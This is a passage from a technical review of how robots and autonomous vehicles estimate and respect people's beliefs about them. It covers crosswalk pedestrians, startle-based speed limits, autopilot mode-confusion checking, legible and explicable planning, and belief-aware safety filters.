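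The main measure was how much each card could teach the learner, compared with the best card available at that point. After feedback that included a correction, people chose more informative cards than after double statements from either of the other learners (p < 0.003 for both). The researchers excluded the random-timing learner's early double statements because early cards have more to teach. Timing also mattered by itself, since after single statements people taught the random-timing learner less well than the other two.

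The overall benefit was less clear. People needed fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the learner that was well timed but not second-order, but the difference across all three learners was not statistically significant (p about 0.08). Callaghan and colleagues found no significant difference in session length or people's confidence. Participants rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, though many wrote that the learners seemed alike or were equally easy to teach.

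This is good evidence that an agent can use an estimate of a person's belief to give better feedback, but the experiment was very different from a physical safety problem. The teacher had unlimited time, and the stakes of a wrong estimate were a few cards and part of a dollar. The learner also needed several cards to detect a bias, whereas a car may detect only one change in a pedestrian's pace before the pedestrian is in its lane. The participants' beliefs were about what the learner knew, not about where a machine was about to move.

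### Aware of the danger, or not

The simulated car in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* is much closer to the crosswalk. Its software represents the pedestrian's state of mind as one number, the danger awareness coefficient, which is either 0 or 1. A pedestrian with a coefficient of 0 cares only about getting across, while one with a coefficient of 1 also tries to keep away from the car.

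The car starts by giving each value of the pedestrian's coefficient a probability of 50 per cent and updates after every movement. The pedestrian can run or walk in either direction, or stop. The model assumes that people take the best action for their coefficient 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose among the five at random. Suppose the pedestrian keeps walking when an aware person would usually turn back. An unaware person does this with a probability of 0.92 and an aware one with a probability of 0.02, so that one step cuts the probability of awareness from 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

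This fast update is useful if the assumptions are right, but real pedestrians are rarely so consistent. In the researchers' simulations, for example, a pedestrian who is aware of the danger but misjudges the car's position reacts late, so the car's estimate is wrong and it may stop unnecessarily.

The car can also flash its high beams when the predicted risk of a collision reaches a limit. In the simulation, a pedestrian who hadn't noticed the danger runs back to the pavement, and the car continues without stopping. A pedestrian who doesn't care about the danger keeps walking, and the car stops.

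But a coefficient of 0 can mean the person hasn't seen the car, is careless, or assumes keeping a safe distance is the car's job. The pedestrian in the crosswalk example is closest to the last, since they have seen the car and think it is giving way. Flashing the headlights could make this worse, because some people would take the flash to mean "go ahead". The car may be able to predict from the coefficient alone that someone will keep walking, but not which signal would stop them.

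### A teddy bear in the wrong place

In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) studied false beliefs that they created on purpose. They adapted a test that psychologists use with children, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child must predict where the owner will look for it. In their online version, 110 people saw where two toys lay in a virtual room. Fog then hid the room and the toys changed places, so participants were wrong about where each toy was when a virtual robot asked them which one to pick up first.

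Each participant saw one of four robots, which considered the person's beliefs and wishes, only their beliefs, only their wishes, or neither. Both robots that considered beliefs told the participant that someone had moved the toys. The one that also considered wishes asked whether to pick up this toy or go to the other one.

People rated the two robots that considered beliefs as more transparent. The transparency score combined how well people understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. Considering wishes as well made no significant difference. The robot that considered only beliefs received the highest trust ratings, but its lead was significant only over the robot that considered neither beliefs nor wishes.

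These results don't show that tracking beliefs is what helped. People might have liked a robot just as much if it had no model of them and simply announced that the toys had moved. The researchers conclude that their method mitigates false beliefs, but the evidence from participants consists of ratings, including one of how well the robot helped them understand the changes.

They also ran the estimator on two scripted encounters. In one, the user has asked for the ball, hears from the robot that the toys have moved, and tells it to pick up the toy in front of it anyway. The software infers that the user still falsely believes this toy is the ball. But someone who believed the robot and didn't mind which toy it picked up first could have given the same instruction.

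The beliefs in this study were about where the toys were, not about what the robot would do next. But a person who is wrong about where a toy is will also be wrong about where the robot will go to fetch it. The study did not test whether correcting mistakes about where the toys are helps people stay out of a robot's way.

### Should robots attribute beliefs at all?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that it is a poor foundation for robots that interact with people. Jung objects to three assumptions behind it: that behaviour gets its meaning from hidden mental states, that people understand each other by inferring those states, and that an observer who takes no part in the interaction has everything needed to infer them.

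Jung draws on sociological studies of conversation to argue that people produce meaning together as they respond to each other. A raised hand in a corridor may be meant as a greeting, but its meaning depends on how the other person responds. At the crosswalk, this suggests that the car's slowing has no fixed meaning for the software to decode. The car should use its own movement to test how the pedestrian responds, then repair any misunderstanding. Jung also points out that large language models give sensible replies by predicting what should come next, without explicitly inferring anyone's mental state.

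Jung accepts that theory of mind has been useful in robotics, and expects robots that rely on it to plateau rather than fail altogether. The alternative also has a problem in traffic. People can repair a misunderstanding in conversation with little harm, but a pedestrian may respond to the car's slowing by stepping in front of it.

A more modest defence of belief estimates is that they only have to summarise the past well enough to predict what the pedestrian will do, even if they don't describe anything in the pedestrian's head. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that an ideal reasoner's current belief contains everything from past observations that matters for future decisions. If pedestrians were ideal reasoners, the car's software could use the pedestrian's current belief in place of the whole history of the car's approach.

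Other summaries may work too. Amann and colleagues predict crossing from the time gap and how fast it is shrinking, without any variable for belief. The software turns each measure into a probability and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, a pedestrian has about an 8 per cent chance of setting off at each look when a car 30 metres away is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second. The chance is 10 per cent if the car is slowing for the bend and 12 per cent if it is braking evenly to a stop. The overall chance that the pedestrian has set off grows with each look. The researchers based the probability curves on earlier studies and tested the planner in simulation.

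*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) does something similar for encounters between two cars. It represents the other driver by a single hidden number, which it tracks with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. The planner also takes into account that some of its manoeuvres would reveal more about that number than others, which is close to Jung's idea of acting as a probe.

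Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mental state. Jung cites Sadigh and colleagues' (2016) work on autonomous cars as an example of modelling the interaction without internal states. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same work as learning the human driver's reward function and count that approach as a form of theory of mind.

Jung's argument is a good reason not to treat the estimate as a reading of someone's mind, but a weaker reason to leave the belief variable out. A prediction based only on distance and speed is the same for everyone at the same kerb, whether or not they have just read "Stopping" on the car's display. The car also needs an estimate of what the person believes if it has to correct a misunderstanding.

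### How the estimate goes wrong

The second step assumes that the person saw what the robot did. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the car will stop, and seeing it brake hard would raise this to 80 per cent. If there is an even chance that the pedestrian was looking at a phone, averaging the two cases gives 65 per cent, which is wrong in either case. The software should track the two possibilities separately until it has evidence about which is true.

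A camera can check whether someone's head is turned towards the car, but this may not show what they believe the car will do. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) lowers its estimate of risk when a pedestrian looks at the car, but acknowledges that looking is momentary and hard to link to awareness. Looking can even lead to a mistaken belief, as when the pedestrian in the crosswalk example sees the car slow, misreads it and steps out.

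People can also hold a belief that isn't on the software's list. In *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), when a car didn't yield, participants thought it hadn't recognised them or had malfunctioned. One thought the owner's attitude might affect the car's behaviour. Someone who thinks the car hasn't seen them might step forward and wave. If the list contains only "it will stop" and "it will drive on", the software will probably infer from the step that the person expects the car to stop.

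Bayes' rule can't reveal this mistake, because the probabilities of the listed candidates always add up to 100 per cent. Designers can add a "something else" candidate, under which every action is moderately likely. Its probability would rise when people behave oddly, but it still wouldn't show what they were thinking. Some methods use an even narrower list. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) assumes that the user knows exactly how the robot plans and is uncertain only about things such as its goal and the starting situation.

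Beliefs also change between encounters, and so does the way people interpret what they see. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) represents this with an internal model that the person keeps revising during the interaction. Someone who lives by the crosswalk may know that every car slows for the bend, so seeing a car slow doesn't change how likely they think it is to stop. A visitor who sees the same car might raise their estimate of the chance that it will stop from 50 to 60 per cent. The software usually can't distinguish between them, and a model fitted to people's first encounters with driverless cars may be wrong a year later.

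These errors are hard to detect because researchers rarely know what the person actually believes. Brooks and Szafir avoided this problem by telling participants what to believe. Researchers can also stop an experiment and ask, although the tea-making study with the robot HERB suggests that what people later say they expected can be unreliable. On a real street, engineers can check only whether the software predicted people's actions, and very different beliefs can lead to the same action.

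Hesitation illustrates the problem because people hesitate for reasons unrelated to what the car will do, such as holding a child's hand, a sore knee or a wet road. Elayan and Kontar's video did not record what people believed, and their definition excluded people who hesitated with no turning vehicle nearby, so the 23 cases can't show how often people hesitate for other reasons.

In the numerical example, suppose two fifths of the people who confidently expect a stop are cautious walkers, who slow at the kerb 70 per cent of the time whatever they expect. After the same hesitation, the weight on a confident belief in a stop is 0.35 instead of 0.14, and the average estimate is 56 per cent instead of 44. A cautious walker may look like someone who has decided to let the car pass, then step off the kerb still 93 per cent sure it is stopping.

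## Rules already in use that tie machines to human expectations

An estimate of someone's belief based on one hesitation can easily be wrong. Engineers can avoid making live estimates by using an experiment or a model to predict what people will expect, then writing a rule that keeps the machine's behavior close to that. Researchers have built such rules for robot arms and planning software, and have used a similar check on autopilots. The tests described here took place in laboratories, in simulation or on simplified models, so they don't show how well these methods would work in a setting like a busy street.

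### A speed limit based on startle

A robot arm that moves too slowly to injure anyone can still startle someone into jerking a hand into its path. Worst-case planning deals with this by keeping the arm at a distance, even when nobody is likely to be startled. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) tried instead to startle people less often. They assumed that people startle when a robot violates their expectations, and looked for the speeds at which it seldom does.

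Twenty-nine people sat at a table with a robot arm and answered a quiz on a tablet, which kept them about as busy as assembly work would. Meanwhile the arm traced squares 44 centimetres from the tablet. After a random number of squares, it moved straight towards the person and stopped 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 centimetres from the tablet, or at its edge. Each person experienced six approaches, one for each distance. They then learned to program the arm and took another quiz during more approaches. In one set of approaches the arm moved at 0.25 metres per second, a common safety limit for teaching a robot by hand. In the other it moved at 0.55 to 1 metre per second.

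Two people independently watched the videos and marked signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinking, jerking shoulders, raised eyebrows or a sudden freeze. They also counted the smile of relief that sometimes followed. One of them did the first round of marking without knowing the purpose of the study. Their agreement was high, at 0.805 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then calculated how often people startled at each combination of speed and distance. They chose 15 per cent as an acceptable frequency and drew a line, the expectation curve, that gives the highest allowed speed at each distance. The speeds they went on to use fit a simple formula:

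v = 0.03 + 1.5 d

Here d is the distance in metres and v is the speed limit in metres per second. At 20 centimetres the arm may move at up to 0.33 metres per second, and at 5 centimetres at up to about 0.1.

A second limit comes from injury data. It depends on how heavy the arm effectively is in its current pose, the shape of the part that would hit the person, and which part of the body is in the way. Within 30 centimetres of the person, the arm moves at the lowest of three speeds:

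v_safe = min(v_task, v_injury, v_expectation)

Suppose the task calls for 1 metre per second, the injury limit is 0.5, and the arm is 10 centimetres away, where the expectation limit is 0.18. The arm moves at 0.18, the lowest of the three. If it were holding something sharp and the injury limit fell to 0.1, it would move at 0.1. The startle rule can only slow the arm down, so it never weakens the protection against injury.

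Eleven more people then went through the same procedure with the limits switched on.

| Distance from the tablet | Arm speed (m/s) | Startle, first coder | Startle, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the rule worked at five of the six distances. This slightly overstates the result, since by the first coder's count the rule also missed the 15 per cent target at 5 centimetres. At the closest distance, the arm moved at 3 centimetres per second and stopped about 4 centimetres from people's fingertips, but it still startled them in a quarter to a half of approaches. Perhaps people didn't expect it to come that close at any speed. The first experiment also tested no speeds below 0.25 metres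 per second, so the limits at the three closest distances were extrapolated.

The samples are also small. A single reaction accounted for a gap of five percentage points between the coders, so each percentage is based on about 20 approaches. Even if the true startle rate at 25 centimetres were 15 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one startle in 20 approaches would be about 18 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers left out the arm's first approach to each person when they calculated the frequencies. That approach startled people far more often than later ones, and the researchers concluded that participants hadn't expected it at all. The speed limit therefore applies to people who already know that the arm may come towards them. A first-time visitor is the person most likely to have a false belief about the robot, but the data behind the limit exclude that first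 encounter.

Fifteen per cent is also an average, so someone who startles easily may do so far more often. The rule can't adjust for this because it uses only the person's position. Kirschner and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for a sleepy worker and a higher one for someone watching closely, perhaps with eye tracking to tell them apart. The robot would then again need a real-time estimate of the person's state, though a cruder one than an estimate of belief.

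Nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest recent work is *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026), which found that a robot's speed profile changed how confident or hesitant it seemed, while its distance had no strong effect on most ratings. Ratings are not startle reactions, but the result raises the question of how much of the startle came from distance. The original data can't separate the effects of speed and distance well, because in the faster approaches the arm moved fastest when it was coming closest. *CALM* (2026) describes a way to set a limit for each person by having participants press a button to stop a robot approaching at 0.4 metres per second. But a deliberate stop shows how close someone will let a robot come, and they could still startle before it gets there.

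### When the pilot's picture and the autopilot disagree

Startle frequencies are a rough substitute for expectations. In a cockpit, engineers can often write the expectations down, because pilots learn from manuals what each switch is supposed to do. A pilot can still believe the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another, which is called mode confusion. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, treat this as one kind of automation surprise, in which a system does not behave as its operator expects.

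One example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. A crew in an MD-88, a passenger jet, had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which switched on altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level it off smoothly and switched altitude capture off, since the levelling mode had taken over that job.

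A tenth of a second later, the captain turned up the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of its levelling mode, and with capture off, nothing would end the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign that it was off was that a label had disappeared from a display.

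*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how software could have found this problem before anyone flew the aircraft. The method describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the conditions something can be in and the rules for how events move it from one to another. The autopilot's machine records which of four modes controls the climb and whether capture is on. The pilot's machine records only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the chosen height. Pressing the capture button switches this expectation on or off, and reaching the height clears it.

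The two machines agree as long as this holds:

pilot expects levelling off = capture is on, or the autopilot is already levelling off

The software then performs model checking, trying every possible order of events and testing the condition after each event. There are only six kinds of event, four of them pilot actions. On a desktop computer of the time, the search took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks the condition.

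| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture | Pilot expects levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | Off | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Climbing | On | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen height | Levelling off | Off | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing | Off | Yes |

The table shows what happened in the simulator. In the third row, the autopilot has already switched capture off, but the pilot's expectation is still true because the aircraft is levelling off. The expectation becomes false only in the last row.

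Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping capture on until the aircraft reached its height. When Rushby put this change into the model, the search found that pressing the button to hold the current altitude cancelled capture, which the pilot would not expect. After he fixed that, the search found another surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel capture after the autopilot had begun levelling off, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the model ignore the button during levelling, and the search found no more surprises. The careful repair by hand had left a surprise in the design even though the finished model had only seven reachable states.

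Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. The two machines then diverged in many ways, so Rushby added a light that shows whether capture is on and assumed that the pilot checks it before every action. The search then found no case in which the pilot's expectation was wrong just after the pilot acted. The remaining errors occurred between actions, and Rushby considered them unimportant because they didn't lead to a surprise when the pilot acted. Near a moving machine, a false belief between checks could matter a good deal.

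A clean result covers every sequence of events in the model, far more than a test pilot could try, but Rushby describes the method as a search for faults, not a proof that there are none. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so someone has to propose a plausible one, and pilots who think differently may meet surprises that the search didn't cover. The model also leaves out timing, so the search can show that a pilot might touch the climb control just after capture switches off, but not how often this would happen. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulations of pilots and automation to use the strengths of both.

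The same search would work on the crosswalk case. The car's machine would include both slowing for the bend and slowing to a stop, while the pedestrian's might have only one rule, that a car that slows will stop. The software would find the disagreement after a single event, so the designers would know about it before the car reached a street. But pedestrians have not read a manual for the car, so the designers would have to guess the pedestrian's rule. A yes-or-no expectation also cannot represent a pedestrian who is 60 per cent sure the car will stop.

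### At most *j* possible goals

A planner can also account for the observer's uncertainty when it chooses a plan. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), the observer starts with a list of candidate goals and receives only partial information about what the robot does. The paper calls a plan *j*-legible if it achieves the robot's goal and leaves the observer with at most *j* goals that the robot might have achieved.

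The observer's belief here is simply the set of situations that the observer can't rule out. If b_n is that set after the last observation, the requirement is:

number of candidate goals achieved in at least one situation in b_n ≤ j

Goals are not weighted by probability, so a barely possible goal counts as much as an almost certain one. When *j* is 1, the observer must be able to rule out every goal except the true one.

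*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example of a robot that manages a port. In a simplified version, the robot has to load the port's only crate, which is red, on to a ship and also take in a delivery. A supervisor knows about the red crate, but the sensors report only that something was loaded or that more cargo arrived. If the robot loads first, the supervisor can work out that the red crate is on the ship. If it first takes in a delivery that could include blue and green crates, the crate on the ship could be any of the three colours. Both plans consist of the same two actions, but the first is 1-legible, meaning that it leaves one possible goal, while the second leaves three.

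The software searches through sequences of actions for such a plan, updating the observer's set after each action. For each situation in the set, it finds the actions that could have produced the latest observation and collects the resulting situations. It accepts a plan only if the final set passes the test. Once a plan has passed, a detour gains nothing, so this requirement is easier to handle than a legibility score, which a planner can keep raising with ever longer detours.

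Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the search finds a suitable plan if one exists, but it may take an impractical amount of time and memory. A task described by five yes-or-no facts has 32 possible situations and more than 4 billion possible sets of those situations. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the task.

The larger problem for safety is that the test applies only after the robot has finished, when the observer receives all the information. In another example by Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot can build a chair or a table, and the observer learns what type of part it is holding. Chairs and tables both need legs, so they suggest that a robot building a chair start with the seat or the back. This is sensible, but their definition doesn't require it. By the end, the seat has revealed the goal whatever the order, so a plan that starts with the legs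 is also 1-legible.

A supervisor who reads a log at the end of the day can wait to learn a machine's goal, but someone standing beside the machine needs to know it while the machine is still moving. Similarly, a car that drives over a crosswalk without slowing any further makes clear that it wasn't going to stop, but only after a pedestrian needed to know.

The guarantee also assumes that the observer knows how the robot plans, understands exactly what each observation could mean and never makes a mistake in reasoning. The same method can also hide the robot's purpose if the planner requires at least *k* possible goals instead of at most *j*. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extends the method to plans that inform one observer and confuse another.

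### Doing what people expect unless it is unsafe

A robot can also avoid surprising people by doing what they already expect, which researchers call explicable planning. But people may expect something dangerous because they don't know what the robot knows. Early methods, such as the one in *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), looked for plans close to what a person would expect but set no limit on how unsafe those plans could be.

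*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot that hands someone a box. The person expects the robot to put it close by, next to a cup. If the cup is empty, the robot should do so. If the cup is full, the robot might knock the cup over and cause an electric shock, so it should use a spot further away. Both cases look the same from where the person sits. Earlier methods scored a plan by a weighted sum of its cost and its distance from the expected plan, and with the wrong weights the robot would put the box by the full cup.

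Their solution treats the two differently. The robot does what the person expects as far as possible, subject to a fixed limit on how much worse the result may be:

choose the plan π with the highest V_H(π), subject to V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R*(s) in every state s

V_H is the total reward a plan would earn if the person's beliefs about the robot were true. The method assumes that people expect the plan with the highest V_H. V_R is the reward the plan would earn under the robot's own, more accurate model, and V_R* is the highest V_R that any plan could earn. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At a δ of 0.9, the robot may give up as much as a tenth of V_R* to behave as expected.

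In one simulation, a robot walks along the top of a cliff. The shortest route is safe and earns 94 points, but the person thinks the ground near the edge is slippery and expects a wide detour, which earns 90. A fall would lose far more points than the detour, so Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ at about 90/94, or 0.957, which would permit the detour and rule out a fall. On a longer cliff, with δ at 0.95, the robot kept away from the edge, but not as far as the person expected.

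In another test of the method, a real robot fetched a napkin. The user expected it to put the napkin beside the plate and did not know that a vase of water restricted its arm. The robot's own best plan was to put the napkin by the vase, away from the user. With δ at 0.85, it moved its whole base closer to the user to get past the vase, then put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase first. Both took more effort than the robot's own best plan but gave the user the expected result.

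The software works this out in advance as a policy that lists what to do in every state. A cliff with 16 squares and four moves on each has about 4.3 billion possible policies. With δ at 0.90, the exact method examined about 149,000 of them and took an hour and a half. A greedy method, which looks for one good policy instead of all of them, examined 19 in about a second.

The limit holds from every state the robot might be in, which is useful if something pushes it off course. But because it is a limit on reward, it protects people only if the designers have set a large enough penalty for accidents. Suppose the best plan earns 100 points and an accident loses 1,000. A plan that also earns 100 but carries a 1-in-200 risk of the accident is worth 95 on average, so it passes at a δ of 0.95. The formula also fails when rewards are negative. If the best plan scores −100, a δ of 0.9 requires a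 score of at least −90, which no plan can reach.

The follow-up, *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025), addresses part of this problem by counting safety costs separately from the task reward. It limits those costs only on average, so a single run can still exceed the limit. Like the earlier work, it assumes what users expect rather than measuring it.

The rule keeps the robot from following a dangerous expectation but doesn't correct that expectation, and a better cost function wouldn't change this. When the cup is full, the robot puts the box in the safer place, but the person still expects it by the cup and may already be reaching for it there. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian expects the car to stop, and normally it can do so easily. But if a lorry is close behind and stopping would be dangerous, the rule lets the car drive on in front of a pedestrian who believes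 it will stop. Unless the designers have included the pedestrian's likely reaction in the car's model, the car may carry on as if the pedestrian knew what it was going to do.

### An average person or a modelled one

The four methods differ in the source of their assumptions about the person and in how much of the work happens before the machine starts.

| Method | Source of the expectation | Offline or at runtime | What it guarantees |
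|---|---|---|---|
| Expectable Motion Unit | Average startle rates in an experiment | Curve offline, speed limit at runtime | Nothing formal; it aims for a startle rate of at most 15% |
| Model checking | A mental model that designers propose | Offline | No disagreement in any sequence the model covers |
| *j*-legible plans | An ideal reasoner with known sensors | Offline | At most *j* possible goals once the plan is over |
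| Safe explicable planning | An assumed model of the user's beliefs | Policy offline, lookup at runtime | Reward close to the best possible |

The startle rule is the only one that limits the machine by what an average person does, and the only one whose expectations researchers measured in people. Its guarantee is the weakest in the table, but it may be the most informative about real workers because the experiment could show it was wrong, and did at the closest distance. The other three give exact results about a modelled person. Those results may not apply to a real person who reasons differently, and the software would not detect the difference.

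A rule based on measurements seems feasible for cars. Researchers could repeat the traffic-light experiment by Lee and colleagues with many braking patterns. Designers could then forbid a car that isn't yielding from slowing in any way that leads more than a set share of people to step into the road. The car in the crosswalk example might have to slow for the bend much earlier, before it is close enough for anyone to think it is letting them cross.

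But the limit would apply at every kerb with a person on it, including someone who has just waved the car on. To set it low enough for the people most easily misled, designers would have to slow or delay the car for everyone else, which is a milder form of the caution that makes robots freeze. The modelled rules don't avoid this either. The planner for *j*-legible plans tracks its observer's beliefs, but it calculates them from the robot's actions. If the pedestrian starts to walk, none of the four methods uses that step as evidence of what the pedestrian expects.

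## Safety filters that include a belief in their state

A safety filter can use a pedestrian's step as evidence if the state it checks includes a belief as well as positions and speeds. Engineers have built several such filters in simulation, using the robot's belief about the person. This is easier than including the person's belief about the robot, because the software can read its own probabilities from memory.

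### The safety value of a physical state

For a car approaching a parked van, a suitable barrier function was simply the distance left over after an emergency stop. Once the other party can move, it is much harder to write such a function by hand. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing one. It treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to stay safe and the person tries to cause a failure, and it solves this equation:

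V(x) = min { g(x), max_a min_u V(f(x, a, u)) },  with u in U

Here x is the physical state, a is the robot's action, u is the person's action, and f(x, a, u) is the state one time step later. U is the set of actions the person might take. The margin g(x) measures how far the state is from failure, for example the distance between the car and the person, and is negative in the failure set. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that ever occurs if the robot acts as well as it can and the person acts as harmfully as U allows. The safe set consists of the states where V is not negative.

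V appears on both sides, so a computer solves the equation by repetition. It starts with V equal to g, which makes V negative only in states that are already failures. After one round, V is also negative wherever the person can force a failure within one step, whatever the robot does. Each further round adds a step, until the values stop changing. The filter lets the planner's action through if the next state has a non-negative value, and otherwise substitutes the action that maximises V. For the car and the parked van, V equals the barrier function, which is 21.7 metres at a distance of 30 metres.

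With a pedestrian, the answer depends heavily on U. Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second and is 7 metres from the person at the kerb, who could be in its path in half a second. V is negative if U includes stepping out, but if U contains only standing still, V is positive and the car may drive on. A belief about the person can therefore make the filter less cautious by removing actions from U.

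### Confidence in a model of the person

The safety monitor that Tian and colleagues designed for cars adjusts U during the drive. Its model of a human driver gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is how well the trajectory serves the driver's aims and β is how consistently the driver pursues them. A driver with a high β nearly always picks the best trajectory, while a β close to zero makes all trajectories about equally likely. The software keeps a probability for each combination of three β values and two roles, leading the interaction or following the robot. It drops trajectories with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the range of steering and acceleration in the rest.

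This makes β a measure of confidence in the model. When a driver acts in ways that don't fit the model, low values of β become more probable, more trajectories become plausible, and U grows back towards the worst case. In 20 simulated roundabout merges with a driver who fitted the model, the monitor's override rate was 4.7, compared with 23.3 for a worst-case monitor. With a distracted driver who didn't fit the model, the rates were almost the same, at 41.7 and 42.1. Neither monitor allowed a collision. A version that relied on the model without inferring β had collisions in a quarter of its encounters with the distracted driver.

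The monitor updates U as it observes the driver, but each safety calculation assumes that U will then stay the same. When a car is 60 metres from a crosswalk, its software may be unable to tell whether someone will cross, but it will have more evidence at 30 metres. A calculation with a fixed U ignores that later evidence, so the car may brake for a crossing that the software could have ruled out in time. The assumption is more dangerous when the software has already dropped crossing from U, because the calculation then makes no allowance for the person starting to cross after all.

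Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, shows how much the timing of learning can matter. A simulated car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which might go straight on or turn. The simulated car used contingency planning, guarding against both possibilities for a while and then committing to a plan for one of them. When it started with the wrong guess and committed after a third of a second, the two cars overlapped by an average of 1.55 metres at their closest. Bajcsy then modelled the car's learning as a dynamical system and calculated the longest it could take to become 90 per cent sure. When the car started with the same wrong guess but waited that long before committing, the average clearance was 0.54 metres.

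The same calculation can find the human behaviour that most slows the robot's learning. In another of Bajcsy's simulations, a person who walked efficiently to a goal revealed it in 1.0 second, while a person who zigzagged to confuse the robot could delay this for 5.1 seconds.

### Adding the robot's belief

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, brought the learning into the safety calculation. They used a joint state, z = (x, w), where w lists the probabilities that the robot gives to each type of person it might be facing. The laws of motion change x, and each new observation changes w, for example by Bayes' rule. Leaving out the part of their equation that concerns reaching a destination, the safety value becomes:

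V(z) = min { g(x), max_a min_u V(F(z, a, u)) },  with u in Û(z)

F moves the whole joint state forward one step, including the probabilities. Failure still depends only on the physical state, but the set of human actions now depends on the robot's belief:

Û(z) = all actions available to any type θ for which w(θ) ≥ ε

Each type has its own range of possible actions, and the filter excludes a type while its probability is below the threshold ε. If ε is zero, the filter excludes no types and becomes a worst-case filter. The filter includes an excluded type again as soon as its probability rises back to ε, and V accounts for this because its calculation includes future values of w.

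### Pedestrian or Segway rider

In the main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. Suppose the person is 6 metres from the car's path and the Segway's direction leads towards it. A rider could reach the path in 0.75 seconds, but a pedestrian would need 3 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres. The car can therefore be much less cautious once it has ruled out the Segway.

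The software estimates the type from how the person moves. It assumes that each type's average speed is the middle of that type's range, which is 0 for a pedestrian and 4 metres per second for a rider. Suppose that speeds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and that both types start with a probability of 50 per cent.

| Person's speed towards the car's path | Probability of a Segway after one observation | After two |
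|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 12% | 2% |
| 1 m/s | 27% | 12% |
| 2 m/s | 50% | 50% |

With ε at 0.2, the car stops guarding against a rider after two observations of someone moving at 1 metre per second. Observing someone at 2 metres per second doesn't change the car's belief, because that speed is equally far from both averages. That person reaches the car's path in 3 seconds, before the car can rule out a rider.

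The game includes this kind of deception because each of the person's actions changes both their position and the car's probabilities. The car can also act to find out more. In one simulation of a larger version, the person hid their type by switching between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements. When the car steered left, the person responded by moving in a direction that a Segway couldn't go. The car then identified the person as a pedestrian, turned right and passed safely in front.

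Hu and colleagues prove that a car starting in a state with a non-negative V can stay safe as long as every action the person takes is in Û(z), a condition they call the inference hypothesis. A rider could violate this condition by moving at 1 metre per second for two observations and then accelerating to 8. The software would soon detect the change, but perhaps not before the rider was in front of the car.

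### Results in five dimensions

To solve the equation accurately, Hu and colleagues simplified the scene to five numbers: three for the car, one for the person's position along a line, and one for the probability that the person was a pedestrian. They ran 1,000 random trials with each of four policies. They then repeated the trials with a person who could break the inference hypothesis. The car ignored types to which it gave a probability below 20 per cent, but this person could act like a type with a probability as low as 5 per cent.

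| Policy | Failures | Mean time | Failures with the hypothesis broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against the most likely type only | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Contingency planning | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Robust: always guards against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Belief-aware: uses the joint state | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

While the hypothesis held, the belief-aware policy was as safe as the robust one and took 25 per cent less time. It was almost as fast as the policy that relied on its best guess, which failed in one trial out of nine. The contingency planner also ignored types below the threshold, but it did not plan for their return.

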